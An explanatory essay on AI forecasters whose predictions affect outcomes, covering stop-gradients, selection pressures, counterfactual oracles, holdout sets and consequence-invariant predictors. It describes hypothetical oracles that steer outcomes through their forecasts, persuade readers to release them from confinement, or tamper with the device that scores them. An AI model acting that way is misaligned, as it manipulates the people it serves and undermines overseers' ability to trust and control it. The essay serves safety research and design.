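Hudson lists four ways a model could come to favour forecasts for their effects, even if no developer sends a gradient through those effects. Developers may train the model with a method other than gradient descent, or some other process may select among finished models. A model trained on historical data may behave differently once its forecasts affect outcomes. Or the model may search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.

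### What blocking the gradient leaves in place

A "stop-gradient" is an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing gradients, even if it varies. In *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyse a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient applied to the outcome. They prove that this training can settle only on a self-consistent forecast, and that it does settle on one if it starts nearby, the slope of the reaction there is below 1, and each adjustment is small enough.

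Small adjustments can also work for some reactions where full retraining fails. At the college with many counsellors, where the slope was −3.5, full retraining never settled on the accurate forecast of about 0.51. If the platform started near 0.51 and moved its forecast only a tenth of the way towards each result, the distance from the accurate forecast would shrink by 45% each round.

A stop-gradient removes the reward for influencing the outcome, but the forecast still influences it. With a stop-gradient, the newspaper's forecast of a bank run would drift down to 0.1 if it started at 0.59, but up to 0.9 if it started at 0.61. Treutlein and Hudson therefore recommend stop-gradients mainly when there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or when a randomly chosen fixed point would probably be safe. They think the safest oracles would forecast only things that they can't affect.

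### Trial and error

Some training methods restore the missing term without anyone calculating it. Suppose the platform tells half its students 0.75 and the other half 0.80, then keeps whichever number gets the better average Brier score. The expected scores are 0.1875 and 0.1840 (lower is better), so with enough students the platform will almost certainly keep 0.80, even though only 76% of the students who hear it will finish. The platform doesn't need to know that students react, because each forecast's score includes the effect of their reaction.

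Treutlein and Hudson point out that this property is shared by two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its outputs. Policy-gradient methods make an output more likely if it scored well. Q-learning estimates the score each output would get and favours the output with the highest estimate. If the platform applied either method to released forecasts, training would push the forecasts towards 0.833.

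This happens faster when people react more strongly. The platform would need about 37,000 students in each half for the difference between 0.75 and 0.80 to reach two standard errors. In the strongly reacting class, where r(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p, about 28 students in each half would be enough to show that a forecast of 1 scores better than the self-consistent forecast of 0.5.

Trial and error can reward influence only if developers score forecasts on outcomes that those forecasts affected. Training on already resolved questions avoids this. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a language model that generates several lines of reasoning about a question, each leading to a forecast. The researchers pair these, rank them by how close their forecasts came to the actual outcome, and fine-tune the model on the rankings. Both forecasts in a pair are scored against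 the same outcome, so neither can rank higher by changing it. A company that sent each customer one forecast and trained on the results would not have this protection.

### Four oracles in an artificial world

Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher, used a numerical example to compare several ways of training an oracle. The oracle forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and its forecast affects both the mean and variance of the outcome. The expected loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the mean, plus the variance.

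| Forecast | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 (cheating) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

A forecast of −2.5 has a lower loss than either fixed point, −2 or 4. It is wrong by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the loss, but it makes the outcome completely predictable. Armstrong added the point at 2.5 by hand to represent cheating, such as tricking the people who run the oracle.

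One oracle always forecast the average of the outcomes it had seen, without accounting for how its forecasts affected them. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, its forecast converged to 4, where the loss is 16. In the rest, its forecast stayed at −5, the lowest allowed, where the loss is 9. Its loss was lower while it was learning than after it had settled.

Two other oracles tried every forecast on a list and then kept repeating the one with the lowest average loss. One had a list of the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It settled on −2 in about half the runs and −3 in the other half, with a loss of 1 each time. The other had a list of every tenth in the same range, and it settled on the cheat at 2.5. The shorter list prevented cheating only because it did not include 2.5.

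The fourth design, which the next section examines, learned only from occasions when a random event replaced its forecast with a 0. It learned to forecast 1, the average outcome when the displayed forecast was 0, and cheating would not have helped it.

Like the platform that retrained after every class, the oracle that ignored its own effect ended up with the largest losses. But Armstrong drew the curves to produce these behaviours, so the example doesn't show how common they are.

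### Selection among models

Training can also reward influence when each model learns by ordinary gradient descent but a second process decides which models to keep. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-performing fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best-performing fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. Gradient descent rewards each copy only for its current prediction, but the selection step can also favour copies that made their later predictions easier.

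Krueger and his co-authors designed two simple "unit tests" to detect this. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier. A model passes if it keeps predicting each number as accurately as it can.

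The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Here the program plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a whole point in the next. The researchers set the program to learn only from its current reward, so it passes by defecting. Cooperation is a failure because it means training has selected for an effect on the future.

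Programs trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training and large populations, the programs often failed, although the loss and rewards were the same. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which made selection more frequent.

One explanation is that the selection step rewards performance over a longer period than gradient descent does. But programs also failed when selection happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is currently receiving the benefit, which leads the selection step to copy it. Q-learning, without a population, failed in 10 of 30 runs for a similar reason, but only from starting conditions that the researchers had chosen to make failure possible.

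Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so a learner that makes the next round easier passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, except with small populations and short intervals between selections. With ten learners and selection after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

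They then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, and the simulation placed an article drawn from the network's predictions at the top of the page. Seeing an article there increased the user's interest in its topic. Users who liked the top article also became more likely to return, so both the mix of users and their interests changed.

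The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 networks, and selected for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the networks accurate sooner, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. To separate selection's effect from that of better predictions, the researchers compared networks with equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more change in users when accuracy was above 60%, and with less change when accuracy was low. Only fairly accurate networks seem to have benefited from changing their audience.

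In the recommender, context swapping had no significant effect on how much users changed under selection, and it slowed learning in networks trained without selection. This was probably because the simulated audiences had become different from one another, so a network that moved to a new one needed to make different predictions. A remedy that depends on interchangeable environments would probably have the same problem with real groups of users.

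These are early results from very small networks and invented users. The researchers programmed the users to change, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase the change. Searches found no similar tests on language-model forecasters from 2025 or 2026. The closest paper, *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026), tested whether telling language models that market movements can reinforce themselves improved their financial forecasts. The effect on accuracy differed between models, and the paper did not test whether training favours influential forecasts.

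This kind of selection can happen without population-based training. A company might give two versions of a forecaster to separate groups of customers and keep the more accurate one. A version that made its customers more predictable would be more likely to be kept. This selects for influence only if the versions affect people differently and the company measures each version's accuracy on the people it affected. In a public contest, where everyone forecasts the same events, making an event more predictable also helps rivals, but a contestant could still gain by moving the outcome towards its own forecast and away from theirs.

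### Models that training cannot tell apart

Two models can have the same training error and still treat their own influence differently. The platform could have obtained any of three programs from its old records. The first forecasts what would happen if nobody heard the forecast, the second looks for a self-consistent forecast, and the third picks the forecast with the best expected score. The programs give identical answers for all the old students, because none of those students saw a forecast. The new student will see hers, and for her the programs give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.833 respectively.

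A million more old records would not show which program the platform has. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, because the data don't determine what the model does in the situations that matter. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who also worked on stop-gradients, call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores any connection between its forecast and the world, and "consequence-aware" if it takes the connection into account. They consider consequence-blindness ideal for safety, but think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that would make it likely.

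They are more hopeful about myopia, which means choosing each forecast only for its own accuracy and not for its effect on other forecasts. They think many training procedures may produce it by default, though nobody can guarantee that. A myopic oracle would not choose forecasts to make next year's questions easier. It could still give the student a forecast of 0.833, because exaggerating improves that forecast's own score.

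Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that historical data give a language model no reason either to account for its own influence or to ignore it. The model's forecasts never affected the data, but the data also contain no cases where its forecast should have had an effect and didn't. The data probably do contain writing by people who considered how their own predictions would be received, so a model could learn this reasoning by imitation.

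Like the stock-market oracle described earlier, a model that reasoned this way and chose its forecasts for accuracy would favour futures that are easy to predict. Those futures aren't necessarily good, since, as Hubinger and colleagues note, dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

People might refuse to act on a forecast of disaster, but this gives only limited protection. Their refusal would favour predictable futures that look good to the people reading the forecast, whether or not those futures are good. Even a forecast of an obviously bad outcome can come true if each person gains by acting on it. For example, investors would all prefer a rising market, but anyone who hears that prices will fall does better by selling.

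Hubinger and colleagues claim only that it is plausible for predictive models to maximise their accuracy in this way, not that they generally will. One reason to expect the opposite is that a program that reports its best estimate is simpler than one that also compares the effects of different reports, and the comparison would have been useless throughout training. Underspecification therefore means that a low training error can't rule out a model that steers, but it doesn't make such a model likely.

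One precaution is to ask the model only about the past, for example about events after the training data end but before the developer built the model. No forecast can affect those events, as long as the model has the date right. This greatly limits what people can ask, and many customers buy forecasts to learn about the future.

### Searching over forecasts

A developer could build the search in directly. Suppose a system generates 100 candidate forecasts for the student, estimates the expected score of each, and releases the best. If each estimate accounts for her reaction to that candidate, the system will choose a forecast close to 0.833. If the system instead scores all the candidates against one fixed estimate of her chances, it will choose the candidate closest to that estimate. The two versions might differ by only a few lines of code.

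A model might also learn to search without a developer intending it. This would lead to steering only if the model represented its own forecast as a cause of the outcome, predicted people's reactions reasonably well, and chose its output by the resulting score. Training on old records rewards none of this directly. Search might still develop because it helps with other tasks, such as predicting a chess player's moves, and the model might then apply it to its own forecasts. The weak results on conditional questions suggest that AI forecasters were still poor at predicting reactions about a year ago, but they may improve.

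*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, argues that a model can make self-fulfilling predictions even without any information about itself, so withholding that information is not a sufficient safeguard. Suppose such a model has learned that the platform's forecasts always come true. To predict whether the student will finish, it starts by assuming that the platform will tell her 0.70, and calculates that she would then finish with probability 0.74. The two numbers should match if the platform is always right, so the model revises the assumed forecast until both are 0.75. The platform reached 0.75 in the same way by retraining on successive classes, but the model does it within one calculation, before any student hears a forecast.

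The post describes other ways to reach the same result. A model might simulate a predictor that simulates another predictor, and so on, until the computer runs out of capacity. If the innermost simulation produces no forecast, the one simulating it predicts 0.70, and each further layer moves closer to 0.75. Two separate models that see each other's latest forecasts could also approach a fixed point, even if neither has information about itself.

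The post's author conceded to a commenter that the revisions would not always reach a fixed point. Changing the assumed forecast to match the outcome can make the rest of the prediction less plausible, so the process may get stuck. The author still expected a good search for plausible predictions to tend towards fixed points, because a story in which a trusted forecaster is right seems more likely than one in which it is wrong. Such a model would need no reward for influencing the student. But if several forecasts would come true, the details of its search could determine which one she hears.

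## Counterfactual oracles

A forecaster can't gain from influencing outcomes if its score never depends on an outcome it influenced. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI oracles tried to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts altogether, for example by having the oracle predict a world that its answer cannot affect. People normally read the answers to their questions, so that world never occurs and nobody can check the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed making that world occur occasionally, at random. Their counterfactual oracle earns a score only when nobody sees its answer.

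### Scoring only the hidden answers

Each question goes through four steps.

1. Someone asks for a number F that will become known later, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E, and give it a small probability.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
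4. With an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not, and S is a proper scoring rule for which higher is better. As long as the answer cannot affect the random draw, the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

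Only the second factor contains o, and it covers only the occasions when nobody reads o. On those occasions the answer cannot change the outcome, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). Proper scoring rules reward honesty when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and the erasure restores that condition. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the average value of F when nobody reads the answer.

A manipulative answer could still change what readers do, but only when the oracle's reward is already zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke model a worst case in which at least one possible answer would get people to release the oracle from confinement, and an ordinary oracle would earn the maximum reward for getting out. Under the erasure scheme, that answer earns nothing, because either nobody reads it or the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero.

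Suppose the course platform hides one forecast in ten. A student who hears no forecast finishes with probability 0.70, so the expected Brier score (lower is better), averaged over hidden and released forecasts, is

0.1 × [(p − 0.7)² + 0.21].

The student's reaction function does not appear in this formula. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.0210. A forecast of 0.833, which was best when the platform scored released forecasts, now scores 0.0228, so exaggerating no longer improves the score.

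But when the platform tells her 0.70, she finishes with probability 0.74. The forecast still influences her, even though the incentive to influence her is gone. Releasing the forecast also makes it four percentage points too low, and the platform has to leave it uncorrected, because raising it to match the results would mean retraining on the platform's own effects again.

### Twenty-six companies

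Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network, using only erasures, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the forecast, company i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. When the forecast is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the company earns 70% of its unaffected profit plus 60% of the forecast.

If b is the unaffected profit and p the published forecast, the profit after release is

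r(p) = 0.7b + 0.6p.

A fully trained network forecasts b, so the company earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b. For a company that would have earned 6, the network forecasts 6 and the company earns 7.8. The self-consistent forecast solves p = 0.7b + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.7b/0.4 = 1.75b, or 10.5 for the same company.

The error curves in the experiment fit this arithmetic. The mean squared error on hidden forecasts fell to zero during training. The error on published forecasts did not, because each published forecast is too low by 0.3b even after perfect training. If all 26 companies come up equally often, that error should level off at about 19.

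Because the slope of the reaction is 0.6, a network that retrained on published profits would eventually forecast 1.75b, and its published forecasts would then have no error. But it would raise each company's profit by 0.75b, while the counterfactual oracle, whose published forecasts have a visible error, would raise it by 0.3b.

The result depends on how people react to the forecast. The student who gives up when her odds look worse than even has a 70% chance if she hears no forecast. A forecast of 0.70 encourages her as much as one of 0.90 would, so either raises her chance by 20 points. In the strongly reacting class, where r(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p, a forecast of 0.70 lowers completion from 70% to 65%. This does less harm than ordinary retraining, which lowered completion to 50%.

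The experiment shows that the reward formula works as its inventors intended, but it doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation. The researchers programmed the investors' reactions, and the network, which outputs a single number, was too simple to plan how to influence them.

### Two copies of the world

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, which makes incentives easy to look for. A system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the system's reward. It can act on the incentive only if another chain leads from its output to that thing. For an ordinary oracle, the arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and on to the reward, so the oracle has both the incentive and the ability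 to influence the world.

Everitt and colleagues represented the counterfactual oracle with a "twin network", which contains two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, but everything the answer doesn't affect is the same in both. For the student, that would include her ability and the difficulty of the course. The answer has an arrow to the copy where people read it, but the only copy that affects the reward is the one where nobody does, so no chain of arrows leads from the answer through its readers to the reward.

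In practice, the platform gets only one of the two worlds for each student. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws the procedure as two diagrams, with a biased coin to choose between them. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so influencing them does not increase it. The answer counts towards the reward only when nobody reads it, and the oracle then has an incentive to influence the world but no way to do so.

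These conclusions depend on the diagram having the right arrows. If a nurse can open the hospital's supposedly hidden forecasts, the real system has an arrow that the diagram lacks. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* gives an example of an arrow that few designers would think to draw. In a Super Mario game, the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which a program could in principle use to rewrite its own reward.

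### Erasures that happen only in a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, removed the need to hide real answers. The oracle's only action is to display text on a screen. Its planning model describes a world in which people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the text that would best predict events in that world, then displays it on the real screen.

Everybody gets an answer, but the oracle loses its source of data, because it has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen and nobody ever sees one. Holtman describes this problem and suggests a partial solution, using records of people who got the answer to a different question. For example, the platform could look at students who asked only which week of the course would be busiest, since that answer contained no information about their own chances. But students who ask about their chances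 may be more worried than students who don't, so the two groups could finish at different rates for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures avoid this problem because they hide answers from a random selection of the people who asked.

A simpler version is to ask a model what would happen if nobody read its answer. The Scientist AI programme includes questions of this kind, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concedes that if the imagined situation contradicts the training data, any probability could seem valid. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so a model that has to assume they did may infer that something strange has happened and base its forecast on that. Actually erasing some answers at random gives the model an ordinary explanation for why nobody read one.

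### Training on randomly chosen cases

Wei Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the design is a familiar kind of machine learning, in which an "erasure" means that the current case has become a training case. The model keeps learning while people use it, by comparing its answers with outcomes that those answers could not affect.

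Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why developers should choose training cases at random, after the model has answered. If the model cannot predict which cases will be used for training, those cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. Good behaviour on them is then evidence of good behaviour everywhere. Christiano expects that developers will rarely need anything as strict as a cryptographic random number generator, but finds it reassuring that a nearly watertight version exists and doesn't require too many resources.

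Old records could not distinguish the three programs that would forecast 0.70, 0.75 and 0.833 for the new student, but randomly erasing some forecasts before students hear them can. Each program has to give its forecast before a random draw decides whether she will hear it. When she doesn't, she finishes with probability 0.70, so the hidden cases favour the program that forecasts 0.70. On average, it would take about 1,300 hidden cases to separate that program from the one that forecasts 0.75 by two standard errors, and about 190 to separate it from the one that forecasts 0.833.

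Wei Dai lists several remaining dangers, one of which concerns human models in particular. A model that can only approximate human behaviour might end up predicting a human-like agent whose values no human has, and hiding the model's answers at random does not prevent this.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that nobody, including the oracle, can manipulate the automated system that compares answers with outcomes. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that this system is a physical device, which a capable oracle might be able to tamper with. Paul Christiano answered that gradient descent would not train the oracle to do this. Wei Dai agreed that the danger lay in the objective the trained program had learned. A program that minimises its real error and one that minimises its recorded error behave identically until tampering becomes possible, so training cannot select one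 over the other.

Wei Dai then noticed that even a program that minimises its real error could do so by changing the outcome, if it could get out of its box. A safe program would ignore any effect it has on the outcome, and he thought this a rather unnatural thing for training to produce. He added a note to his post saying he no longer thought tampering was impossible. This concern is remote for a model that forecasts completion rates, but it applies in full to systems of arbitrarily high intelligence, for which Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their oracle.

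### Withholding forecasts from a random group

For a human model, an erasure scheme is a randomly chosen group of people whose forecasts nobody sees or acts on. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a group, called a holdout set, for medical risk scores. Its purpose is to prevent bias, not manipulation. In the hospital described earlier, the nurse's follow-ups biased the next model's predictions for high-risk patients. A holdout set provides training data from patients whose care the score did not guide.

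The same group allows a hospital or a platform to measure how its forecasts affect outcomes. In the student example, 74% finish after hearing a forecast of 0.70, and 70% finish after hearing nothing. Because chance alone decides who hears a forecast, the difference is the effect of releasing it. With about 1,000 students in each group, that difference would reach two standard errors. The method would also show how patients with a bleak forecast fare when their doctors don't know about it.

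The most obvious drawback is that the platform needs more data. To estimate the completion rate of students like this one with a standard error of one percentage point, it needs about 2,100 of them to go without a forecast. If it hides one forecast in ten, it has to wait for about 21,000 such students, while a platform that learned from everybody would need only about 2,100. For a rare type of student, this could take years.

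People in the withheld group also lose any benefit from the forecast. Since hearing 0.70 raises a student's chance by four points, about 84 of those 2,100 students fail to finish who would have finished if they had heard it. A larger group makes the forecasts better for everyone else, but more people miss the benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed methods for finding the best size and demonstrated them on a recent risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

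A simplified calculation shows how the trade-off behaves. Suppose N people need forecasts and the platform withholds n of them, where n is small compared with N. Each withheld person loses h on average, and errors in the forecast cost everyone else k/n each, because more data means smaller errors. The total loss is about

hn + kN/n,

which is lowest at n = √(kN/h). With h = 0.04 and an invented k of 1, the best group is 500 out of 10,000 people, but only 1,000 out of 40,000. The share of people who go without help falls as the service grows, so the scheme is cheapest for large platforms and most expensive for small hospitals and rare conditions.

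Hudson objected to withholding care at random, but withholding a forecast is milder, because doctors can still treat every patient in the holdout set on their own judgement. If a mortality score makes doctors give up on patients who could have lived, the patients whose scores are withheld are better off. But a hospital that already trusts its score will find it hard to justify hiding a warning, especially where the score has the largest effect.

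### How a hidden answer can leak

The proof depends on the erasures being random and complete. If the platform hid forecasts only at weekends, a model could learn to be accurate at weekends, but its weekday forecasts, the ones people read, would get no training. An oracle that could predict which forecasts would be hidden would have no incentive to make the others accurate, since its reward for those would be zero regardless.

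Completeness means closing every route by which a forecast affects people. If the platform's software uses the forecast to decide which students are offered tutoring, the forecast can affect a student even if she never sees it. Small leaks need not be disastrous. Suppose one hidden forecast in ten reaches the student. Her chance of finishing in the scored cases is then 0.69 + 0.02p, so the slope is a tenth of what it was, and the best-scoring forecast is about 0.708 instead of 0.70. This example assumes an oracle that can only nudge people a little with a number. If one piece of text could persuade someone to hand over control, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, a single leak might be disastrous.

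People may also work out a hidden answer. A student whose forecast is missing can ask a classmate with the same marks what the platform told him, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it again. Even if nobody can guess the number, knowing that it exists may affect people, as in Naito and Shirado's game with the two boxes. That effect doesn't bring back the incentive, because it is the same whatever the oracle answered. But it means the oracle forecasts what people do when there is a forecast they can't see, which may differ from what they would do if there were no forecast.

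This problem is most serious when people respond to a missing forecast. In Hudson's intensive-care example, a forecast above 70% triggers extra care that cuts certain patients' risk of dying from 90% to 20%. If doctors give standard care whenever a forecast is missing, the oracle learns to predict 90%, doctors who see that forecast give the extra care, and 20% of the patients die. Now suppose that doctors give the extra care as a precaution when a forecast is missing. Patients whose forecasts are missing then die at a rate of 20%, so the oracle learns to predict 20%. Doctors who see that forecast give only standard care, and 90% of their patients die, even though the oracle is as honest and as correctly rewarded as in the first case.

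The hospital therefore has to decide in advance what doctors do when a forecast is missing, because that decision determines what the forecast means. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about questions such as "Will this treatment work?" The answer is useful only if the hospital gives the treatment when the answer is erased, since otherwise the oracle has no result to learn from.

Hiding one person's forecast achieves little when outcomes depend on the crowd. A driver who gets no forecast still meets the traffic created by everyone who did, and a voter who gets none may hear one from a neighbour. This can also restore a weak incentive to influence people. If a company keeps whichever version of its model scores best on hidden cases, it may favour a version whose released forecasts make everyone more predictable, including the people who never saw them.

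The remedy is to hide the forecast from the whole audience at once, which makes scored cases scarce. A forecaster who hid one presidential election in ten would get to score one about every 40 years. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a single erasure to cover many questions, with the reward

R = I_E × [S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m)],

so one hidden election could provide results from every state. Those results tend to move together, though, so fifty states from one night teach the oracle much less than fifty separate elections would.

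Other oracles cause a different sort of leak. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that when an erasure happens, people must not put the same question to a second oracle. Suppose the platform has two counterfactual oracles, each with its own one-in-ten erasures, and whenever it hides one forecast it shows the student the other. Most of the students in each oracle's hidden group then hear a forecast after all. If both oracles give the same forecast p, the completion rate in their hidden groups is

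0.9(0.6 + 0.2p) + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.61 + 0.18p,

and the forecasts settle at about 0.744. That is much closer to the self-consistent forecast of 0.75 than to the 0.70 that the platform wanted. Neither oracle gains by influencing the student, but each has learned to predict a world in which the other one influences her.

Rival companies that sell forecasts of the same event could end up in this position unintentionally, because each would hide its forecasts at different times. They could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that they all hide their forecasts at the same time, but competitors would have to cooperate and customers would have to accept sometimes having no forecast from anyone.

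*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a case in which hiding all the predictors' answers together might not be enough. Another AI system could predict what a hidden answer would have been, and people could act on that prediction. The hidden answer would then affect the world without anyone seeing it, and the model that gave it would again have an incentive to influence the world through its answers. Hubinger and his co-authors are generally pessimistic about having a model assume that nobody looks at its output. They see somewhat more hope in having it predict only worlds without powerful AI systems, though that would be an increasingly strange thing to ask.

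### A forecast of a world without readers

Heitzig objects that the forecast answers the wrong question even if the erasure scheme works perfectly. The forecast assumes that its readers never learn the answer, and reading it makes that assumption false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast gives what would have happened had they not read it. The student reads that her chance is 0.70 when it is 0.74, and the investors read that a company will earn 6 when it will earn 7.8.

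One reply is that people often ask for a forecast because they want to change the outcome. The counsellor, for example, phones every student with a forecast below 0.5, which raises their chance of finishing from 0.2 to 0.9. No single forecast can be accurate after release, but a counterfactual oracle can still give the counsellor what she needs to know, which is the student's chance of finishing if she does nothing. It forecasts 0.2, she phones, and the student probably finishes. Holtman similarly argues that someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks wants predictions that will prevent themselves from coming true.

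Readers might also correct the forecast themselves. An investor who knew the rule for the 26 companies could read 6 and expect 7.8. But if every investor made this correction and acted on 7.8, the profit would rise to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. If they all foresaw that too and acted on 8.88, it would rise to about 9.5, and further rounds would bring it towards the self-consistent value of 10.5. The oracle would still have no incentive to push profits up, but its readers would reach the forecast it was designed not to give. A single investor whose trades barely move the price could safely make the correction alone.

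Heitzig's objection is strongest when many people read the same forecast and each needs to know what the others will do. A driver leaving a concert needs a forecast that accounts for the other drivers hearing it, not a forecast of how fast the small road would be if nobody had mentioned it. Heitzig's own proposal accounts for readers' reactions, although it keeps the no-forecast probability as one end of its reported range.

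## Training that ignores consequences, and rules for choosing among self-consistent answers

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence people because it forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to remove that incentive from a predictor whose answers people do read. Their predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training must not depend on the effects those answers actually have. The paper is a theoretical preprint from the Scientist AI programme. It lists requirements for such a predictor and proves some results about it, but reports no trained model.

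### Putting the forecast into the question

The predictor, Q, takes a statement y and some context x and returns the probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

The prior P_0 spreads probability over many possible causal explanations of the world. Conditioning it on D_n, a fixed dataset of n records, gives the posterior, which shifts probability towards the explanations that fit the records best. The training loss is zero only if Q agrees with the posterior on every question, so training has a single target.

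A preparatory step marks each record as either an established fact or a statement somebody made. If a teacher wrote that a pupil would fail, the dataset records only that the teacher wrote it, and Q must estimate separately whether it was true. This matters because a language model trained to continue text might imitate people who chose their predictions for the effect they would have. Q's training would use such writing as evidence about the writers, without rewarding Q for imitating it.

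The forecast that the platform releases is a separate variable, Q̃, and do(Q̃ = q) means that somebody sets it to q. For the student,

Q(she finishes | do(Q̃ = q)) = 0.6 + 0.2q,

and the answer is 0.70 if the platform releases nothing. Each of these questions has one correct answer because it already states what she hears. Q therefore doesn't have to find a forecast that would come true.

Setting a forecast differs from observing one. Suppose the platform has mostly sent forecasts of 0.9 to students with high marks. An analyst who finds a 0.9 in an old record can infer that the student probably had high marks. But if the platform decides to send a student a forecast of 0.9, that decision doesn't change the marks she already has. Training must therefore teach Q that an intervention changes the probabilities only of later events.

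Records from before the platform sent any forecasts don't show how students react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. They also assume that the causes of future events were already present in the past. If students have never received such accurate forecasts, their earlier reactions may be a poor guide to how they will react to these.

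### What training may not use

No part of training may favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. This applies to the loss, the parameter updates and the choice among saved versions of the model. It rules out trial and error on released forecasts and keeping whichever version turned out more accurate after release. The platform's training could no longer favour 0.80 over 0.75 for its better score, because it would never use the score of a released forecast.

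Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to enforce this. Q first learns explanations of the past from the records alone. A stop-gradient then holds those explanations constant while Q learns to forecast future consequences. They have not yet shown that this is enough to meet their formal requirement, which concerns relabelled futures.

### Relabelling the future

Suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow whether a town builds a library in the north or the south, and the records don't distinguish the two sites. If someone swaps "north" and "south" in every question about the future, a predictor that doesn't favor either site should give the same answers, while one that skewed its forecasts to get the library built in the north would give different ones.

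Bengio and colleagues generalise this test. A relabelling σ matches every possible world with another that has the same past, without changing any prior probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ.

The exact posterior has this property, and the proof is short:

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy and σx and D_n) / P_0(σx and D_n)

= P_0(y and x and D_n) / P_0(x and D_n) = P_n(y | x).

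The first line is the definition of conditional probability, with D_n unchanged because the records are from the past. The second line follows because σ preserves prior probabilities. The posterior depends only on how well the possible explanations fit the records, so a preference about the future cannot affect it.

They illustrate what this prevents with a counter that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the released forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the counter toward +10 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the counter is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

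A predictor that is invariant under swapping up and down can't steer the counter toward +10 from both +5 and −5. If it gives an upward move a probability of 0.75 at +5, it must give a downward move a probability of 0.75 at −5, which would push the counter away from +10.

However, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a predictor that always pushed the counter back to zero would pass the swap test. So would one that pushed it further from zero on whichever side it was. Each move would then have a probability of 0.75 in one direction, which makes the counter easier to predict while treating up and down alike. Swapping labels is less likely to detect a bias towards predictable futures than a bias towards a particular future. Other relabellings may detect it, but the preprint does not analyse how many useful ones a realistic setting would provide.

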